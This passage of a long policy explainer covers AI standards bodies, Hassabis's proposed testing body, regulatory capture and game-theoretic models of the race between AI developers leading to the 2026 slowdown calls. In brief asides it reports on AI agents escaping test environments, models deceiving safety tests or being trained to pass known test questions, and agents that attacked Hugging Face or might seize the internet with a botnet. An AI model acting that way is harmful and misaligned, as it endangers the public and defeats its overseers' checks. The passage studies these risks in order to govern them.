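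For the leading American developers, the sceptics are mostly right so far about California, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. It is less clear whether they are right about Europe, because the Commission has only had the power to fine developers or withdraw models since August, and a company may behave differently once it has seen a rival pay a $2 billion fine.

China's rules have the most visible effect on models. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, typically refuses to answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A government that tests models before release can change how they behave, though China's government has used this power mainly to control political speech.

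## Who writes technical standards for AI, and do they bind anyone?

The Chinese rule that a model must refuse 95 per cent of forbidden questions comes from a document written by a committee of standards experts, not from a statute. China later reissued the document as a recommended national standard. Compliance is not compulsory, but a company that ignores the standard will have trouble getting its model registered.

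European legislators also leave this kind of detail to others. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applicants, and in a trial it misjudges 500 out of 10,000, making it 95 per cent accurate. If 1,000 of the applicants are over 55 and 200 of the mistakes concern them, the software is wrong about 20 per cent of older applicants but only about 3 per cent of the others. It would pass a test that required 90 per cent accuracy overall and fail one that required 90 per cent for every age group. The act contains neither test, so whoever writes one could decide whether the company can sell its software.

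### From the AI Act to a harmonised standard

In May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, data quality and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. They gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21, where experts nominated by the national bodies draft a text and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then collect public comments and vote on the draft, normally twice, with larger countries' votes counting for more.

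A text that passes the vote becomes a European standard. It becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has checked that it fulfils the request and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the parts of the act that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

Companies may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but this can be expensive. A company whose software identifies people by their faces can generally certify its own product if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it needs approval from an outside body. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public's interest in reading them overrides the copyright of the bodies that sell them.

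A single standard covering hiring, exam marking and border control can hardly set one accuracy figure for all three. It is more likely to require each company to choose a measure, justify a threshold and record the result, which leaves part of the decision to the companies the law was supposed to constrain.

The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late. To save time, they had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts and let a draft skip its second vote if it passed the first, which gave people fewer chances to object.

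The delay also changed the law. The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. A slow committee could have delayed rules that elected legislators had already passed. The legislators instead fixed the date at December 2027, which still gave companies 16 more months before the rules applied.

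### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's request did not cover general-purpose models. Their developers can use a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but less than a year after the work began. The process was much quicker than the one for harmonised standards, largely because a small team wrote the code and no national bodies had to vote.

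Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed. But a signatory can show that it meets those duties by following the code, while Meta has to explain and defend its own methods and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission may also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. The code does not create the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

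The code leaves much of the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer, which defines its own risk levels and has to justify them. The code is stricter about outside checks, requiring a developer to bring in independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. California's legislators removed a comparable requirement from SB 53.

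### Who joins, who pays and who votes

| Body | Who can take part | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC committee 21 | Experts from national standards bodies; European consumer, worker, environmental and small-business groups | Mostly the experts' employers and the national bodies | National bodies, with weighted votes |
| ISO/IEC subcommittee 42 | Experts from national standards bodies worldwide | Mostly the experts' employers and the national bodies | National bodies, with one vote each |
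| NIST | Anyone can comment | US taxpayers | NIST, under the Commerce Department |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models | Member companies | Member companies |

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, set up subcommittee 42 in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. Auditors can certify a company against it. The certificate covers procedures, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that ISO's standards mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act protects the people AI affects. Committee 21 therefore couldn't simply copy them.

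NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after a long public consultation. Nobody outside the government votes on it, and a president can order changes. In July 2025 Trump told NIST in his AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration replaced its original choice to direct CAISI, which is part of NIST, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

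Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes non-binding reports on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous abilities. But SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the forum is an obvious source of those.

### Hassabis's standards body

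In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American body to test frontier models. He modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Industry would provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

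The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, wherever they come from and whether their weights are public or not. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would initially help design the tests, but a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, so Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

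People who rarely agree supported the proposal. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and Satya Nadella endorsed it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also endorsed it, preferring it to direct government regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

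Their praise committed them to little, because the first stage was voluntary. FINRA has power over brokers because American law makes almost every firm that sells securities to the public join it, and a firm that FINRA expels can't carry on that business. No law makes AI developers join a comparable body. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with a clear legal right to hand powers to a self-regulatory body and supervise it. Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory.

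The Trump administration considered putting a new AI regulator under the SEC, and officials circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

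In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found that nobody had set out what it could do to a company that broke the rules. The working group had also not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI.

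On 30 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House. It calls for stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a new regulator, were willing to sign it.

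The proposal has led to a plan and probably encouraged some promises, but the White House has not approved Hassabis's main idea, a federally supervised test that a model must eventually pass.

### Capture and expertise

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Standards are especially vulnerable to it because writing them is slow, technical and mostly unpaid. A large company can send an engineer to meetings one day a week for three years, but a charity with five staff usually can't.

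In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, published a count of committee 21's 143 members by employer. Companies and consultancies employed 55 per cent of them, and civil society groups employed 9 per cent. The count doesn't show who wrote the drafts or won the arguments, and companies also disagree, as Google and Meta did over the federal regulator. Still, many more members of a committee like this will raise the cost of a safeguard than the harm to a rejected job applicant.

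FINRA's record is also discouraging. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found at least 13 brokerages that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has said its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

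Capture could also hurt rivals. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the planned Standards Authority's first round of assessments, according to 李, but its standards could apply to them later. They might then have to pass tests that their three biggest competitors had designed around those competitors' own models.

The usual argument for letting AI companies write the tests is that nobody else knows enough to do it. There is a lot of truth in this, because abilities such as escaping from a test environment appear first inside the companies, and an outsider might write a test that was already obsolete. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setters and auditors more than a regulator under White House control.

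*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence and health agencies should set hazard levels for AI, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Government scientists probably know more than any AI company about how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, and much of what they know is secret.

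Expertise also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate that a test misses one deceptive model in 50. Whether that is good enough to release models depends on who would be harmed and who would benefit, and the engineer has no special authority to decide that. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from an American advocacy group, sensibly proposes that developers contribute to standards but that the government write them. Its minimum standards could rise but could never allow a lower margin of safety than before. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the government could require it of every developer. Some developers might hide a good safeguard to avoid this, though others would publicize it so that their rivals had to pay for it too.

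### How a voluntary standard can bind

A law can attach penalties to a standard that has none of its own. In Texas, for example, companies that discover their own violation of the state's AI law may have a defence if they substantially follow NIST's framework. SB 53 could have a similar effect on standards from the Standards Authority. If a developer wrote those standards into its published safety framework and then ignored them, California's attorney general could sue, unless the developer had rewritten the framework first.

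Contracts can also make a standard binding, without legislation. Shops that accept payment cards follow a security standard that the card companies wrote, because otherwise they risk fines or losing the ability to take cards. A hospital could refuse to buy AI from any company that lacks a particular certificate. It would have more success with a small supplier than with one of the few developers of frontier models. No customer can impose conditions on a model that a developer uses only internally.

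Insurers have an even longer history of enforcing standards. American fire insurers helped pay for Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s, because bad wiring cost them money. AI insurers could charge less for a model that had passed a good test. But some would rather not insure AI at all, and since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers also pay only up to the policy limit, however much damage an AI causes.

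Courts may use a standard to judge whether a company was careless. This gives companies a reason to want standards, since following one is useful evidence of reasonable care, though it doesn't guarantee that they will win. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners didn't provide radios at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that the courts must in the end decide what is required.

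## Why do developers race when each would prefer a slower pace?

An AI developer that slows down for safety may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Tugboat owners did not face this problem with radios, which cost little and did not send business to competitors. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international slowdown in a 2026 petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they accepted that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

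This is a collective action problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a large group of rational, self-interested people will usually not work voluntarily towards a goal, even if all of them would gain from it. Each member bears the full burden of his own effort, receives only a small part of the benefit, and shares in whatever the others achieve anyway. Olson allowed two exceptions, coercion and a separate reward that only contributors get. He thought most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

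Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and Olson was less pessimistic about small groups. He expected them to make some voluntary effort, though usually less than would be best for the group, and observed that smaller members tend to exploit larger ones. A large developer might pay for safety research that smaller rivals use for free. The billions of people who will live with the results are a large group, so Olson would not have expected them to organise for slower progress even if most of them wanted it.

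The best-known example in the economist Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) comes from ice hockey. After a stick badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, one player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that he still appeared on television without one. The players' separate choices left them at risk of head injury, though nobody had decided that they should be.

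### Two games between two developers

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, has one rival, Birch. Each can race, or it can pace, which means slowing the improvement of its models so that safety work can keep up. The table gives Alder's payoffs in two games, and higher numbers are better. Birch's payoffs mirror Alder's.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
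| Both pace | 3 | 4 |
| Alder paces, Birch races | 0 | 0 |
| Alder races, Birch paces | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does. Racing gets Alder 4 instead of 3 if Birch goes slowly, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch races. The same is true for Birch, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both went slowly.

Better information doesn't help them, because Alder would race even if it knew for certain that Birch would pace. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a law that fines any developer that races. Any fine above 1 would make pacing the better choice for Alder, whatever Birch does. With a fine of 2, Alder's payoff would fall to 2 if it raced alone and to −1 if both raced.

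The assurance game differs only in that Alder would rather pace with Birch than win alone, perhaps because it fears a disaster more than it wants the prize. Its best choice now depends on what it expects Birch to do. If *p* is the chance that Birch paces, pacing is worth 4*p* to Alder on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Pacing is better if *p* is more than one half. At 60 per cent, Alder expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.2 from racing, so it paces. At 40 per cent, it expects 1.6 from pacing and 1.8 from racing, so it races, although both companies would prefer to pace together.

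Here Alder needs good evidence about Birch's plans, but nobody needs a fine. A promise from Birch is weak evidence, because even if Birch had decided to race, it would get 3 instead of 1 by persuading Alder to pace. An inspector who could see how Birch was using its chips would be more convincing.

It isn't obvious which game real developers are playing. That depends on how much they value winning, how likely they think a disaster is, and how much of the damage would fall on them. They also make these choices repeatedly, so a company that races now may provoke its rival to race later.

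### From two developers to five

A pact gets more fragile as more companies join it. If each of five developers keeps the pact with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, all five keep it only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Suppose one racer is enough to ruin the pact, and the payoffs are those of the assurance game. The other four developers all keep the pact 66 per cent of the time, so Alder should still keep it too. With eight developers, the other seven all keep it only 48 per cent of the time, so Alder should race. If inspections raised each company's reliability to 0.98, a pact of five would hold 90 per cent of the time.

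A pact can work without everyone. Schelling looked for the smallest coalition whose members gain by restraining themselves even if everyone else carries on, though they may resent the free riders. But he warned that in some cases the number of outsiders matters more than the size of the coalition. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, no group of restrained whalers can save the whales or benefit from trying. Similarly, four careful AI companies might gain nothing from a pact if a fifth could catch up and overtake them.

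How much one defector matters also depends on what the companies are trying to provide. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguished goods that depend on the smallest contribution from goods that depend on the largest. A flood wall is only as good as its lowest section, so a landowner who neglects his section wastes everyone else's work, but a cure for a disease needs only one successful laboratory. Hirshleifer showed that people are more likely to contribute too little to the second kind of good, where each can wait for someone else to succeed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments.

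Containing dangerous AI agents is like the flood wall, because one developer's escaped agents can attack everybody. A published safety method is more like the cure, since every company can copy it. Hirshleifer's theory therefore predicts too little safety research but gives some hope for containment. That hope is weaker in a race, because the least careful developer might win the market, while a landowner gains almost nothing from having the lowest wall.

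### When everyone means well

The unilateralist's curse, discussed earlier in connection with published weights, can arise even when every party wants what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several such parties, each of which estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and a typical error is 1, one party alone would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of four would do so about half the time.

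Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block a joint effort. If every developer had to sign a pact to slow down, the one with the lowest opinion of the pact would decide whether it took effect.

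Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties share their evidence, defer to the group's judgement, or set a higher bar for their own estimates before acting alone. Fines would not be the natural remedy, because nobody is seeking private gain. Under one set of assumptions, four parties who understood the problem would each act only if they estimated the action's value at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Deferring to the majority would indeed stop a lone whistleblower as effectively as a reckless inventor. The argument for deferring is strongest when the action is irreversible, as publishing a model's weights is.

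### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

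Suppose *n* teams are racing, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when *se*/*µ* equals 1/*n*, so it chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety.

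Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *µ* is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
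| Five, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility usually make a disaster more likely, and so, less obviously, does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has no particular reason to take a desperate risk. But if capability matters little and hostility is low, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut safety.

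The teams in that model choose once and can't react to what they see, so its result may not justify secrecy between developers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Secrecy does harm in this case because a firm that hides a new AI system for a while can build up a lead before its rival finds out and responds, which makes cheating on a slower pace more attractive. Knowing promptly what a rival is doing therefore helps both firms restrain themselves, even though knowing how strong it is may be dangerous.

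Fudenberg and Koh also question whether every developer would prefer a slower pace. When the danger is low enough, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits, and people outside the firms might see it differently. At a middling level of danger, both firms would earn more by pacing, but racing and pacing are each stable, as in the assurance game. A firm can't reach the better outcome by slowing down on its own. In a worked example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. Faster progress on safety and more patience about profits both favour pacing.

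*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. If there were no prize for arriving early but each company still chose its own speed, the period would last 55 months and the risk would be 12 per cent.

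These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and made the prize important enough for companies to race at that speed. The model therefore isn't evidence of how much the prize matters in reality. The common limit would also nearly halt research on more capable models, which would get 0.06 per cent of compute, compared with 50 per cent in the race.

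Gan's comparison of remedies is more useful. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. On its own, requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5 per cent would make all three race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects the companies' September commitment at the White House, which sets no limit on speed, to do little to slow them.

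All these models simplify heavily. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, has two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may have many. The models also treat each company as a single rational decision-maker, which OpenAI clearly was not in November 2023.

### Cooperation without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Many ruined the resource, as Olson's logic suggests people will unless someone forces them to stop. But many others made rules, watched each other and kept the resource going for generations.

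In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom describes laboratory versions of the problem. Eight people could each invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. They would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Theory predicted 64, and they invested even more. Once they could talk face to face, their earnings rose sharply, although nobody enforced their promises. When they could fine each other but not talk, they spent so much on fines that they lost much of the gain. Groups that talked and adopted their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum.

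In her field studies, Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet and failed ones did not. About two-thirds of the more than 100 studies in a later review supported her findings.

| Ostrom's condition | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly met: there are few leaders, but others can join them |
| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs fairly | Not met: there is no agreed rule on pace |
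| Most people affected by the rules help to make them | Met for large companies, not for the public |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Barely met: audits cover safety, not speed |
| Penalties that start low and rise | Not met |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Not met |
| A government that accepts the users' right to make rules | Uncertain, because of competition law |
| Several connected layers of rules | Partly met: the layers exist but fit together badly |

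Competition law is an obstacle to agreeing on a slower pace. It is meant to stop rivals from cooperating in ways that hurt customers, and an agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel restricting output. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from working together on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation they would allow.

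*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, tries to design a pact with these problems in mind. It proposes that when tests find a sufficiently dangerous ability in one company's model, all frontier developers should pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions, ranging from a voluntary pause that relies on public pressure to one required by law. The voluntary version has no monitoring or enforcement by default. In another version, a single auditor tests several companies' models and alerts the other companies when it finds a dangerous ability, which might also reduce the competition-law problems.

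The leading AI companies are few enough that their heads could fit around one table, which gives them an advantage over most of the fishers and farmers Ostrom studied. But their problem is harder in other ways. Fishers can see their catches shrink, and a village can punish small offences before they grow, whereas a developer's first serious violation might be a training run that nobody outside the company notices. Overfishing also hurts the fishers themselves, while most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who had no part in the race.

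### Is the race an excuse?

Critics say that AI companies chose to enter the race and now use it to excuse whatever they do next. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that somebody was almost certain to build advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and in July he announced xAI. Each founder could say that the technology was coming anyway, a claim that became more plausible with every new company.

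Such beliefs can create the race in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where Alder races whatever it expects Birch to do. In the assurance game, each company paces only if it is confident enough that the other will. If Alder and Birch each think the other has a 40 per cent chance of pacing, both will race, and each will then take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. An executive who says publicly that a race is inevitable lowers those estimates further.

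People can also misjudge a rival. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about the possibility of an atomic bomb until war broke out in 1939, then told colleagues because he feared Germany was building one. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

An experiment offers some evidence that people race because others do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but put their winnings at risk. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Those who started with the unsafe option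 often kept choosing it. But these patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the original predictions about risk had failed. The danger also fell only on the participant who took it, whereas the dangers of AI also fall on others.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries, at least, are not forced to race. In its model, a country that races develops AI faster but less safely, and both sides can choose a moratorium out of self-interest. A moratorium is more likely if the loser of a safe race would still do fairly well.

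The critics are right that nobody forced these companies to begin and that talk of a race can help produce one, but that doesn't make the current pressure imaginary. If Anthropic stopped training tomorrow, its rivals would probably take most of its customers, and it would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for compute.

But companies sometimes overstate how far the prisoner's dilemma excuses them. Alder has a reason to race while others do, but it has an equally strong reason to welcome a rule that binds everyone, since it gets 3 if both companies pace and 1 if both race. A developer that blames the race for its pace and also fights every common rule either doesn't want to slow down or objects to the proposed rules for some other reason. Mark Zuckerberg's opposition to a federal regulator fits both explanations. Anthropic's request for a law that would let the government block unsafe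 models is more consistent with wanting to escape the race, though a company can support a law in general and resist its details.

OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI is not publicly known to have decided that any rival fits this description.

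## What followed when AI leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

Developers who race only because they fear being overtaken should welcome a chance to slow down together. On one Saturday in September 2026, the leaders of four of the biggest AI developers publicly supported a slower pace. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused or delayed some training, but no two companies had publicly agreed on a limit.

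### A request to Washington

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it.

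A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,386. Dario Amodei signed, as did Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

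Some of these people can order a training run, and others advise someone who can. They asked the government to help them restrain decisions their own companies make. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February. Its safety policy had committed it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this promise with more flexible responses. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

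### Amodei's three steps

On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though he might find it hard to get them to agree. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) points out that OpenAI was also short of compute. It had recently launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

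The next day, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also thought that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

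Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. His plan had three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
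|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have | Each developer | Start immediately |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Nothing |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Nothing |

Anthropic promised to let outsiders inspect it but did not promise to slow down. Inspection could still make a later promise to do so easier to believe. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", presumably because of competition law.

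He also said democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's. If that lead were eight months, for example, they could give up at most eight months before Chinese developers overtook them. That is less than the extra year or two he wanted, so his plan would need either a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing. The same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which might lengthen the lead but might also make an agreement harder to reach.

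### Nine hours of agreement

Musk endorsed the essay about an hour after it appeared, writing "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

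The endorsements quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) did not include a speed, a date or a model to delay. Altman was the most specific. Berkowitz reports that he promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

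All four men also had self-interested reasons to sound cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, Jacob Coxon's resignation had alarmed the public, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that supporting a slower pace may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing to end open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

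### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

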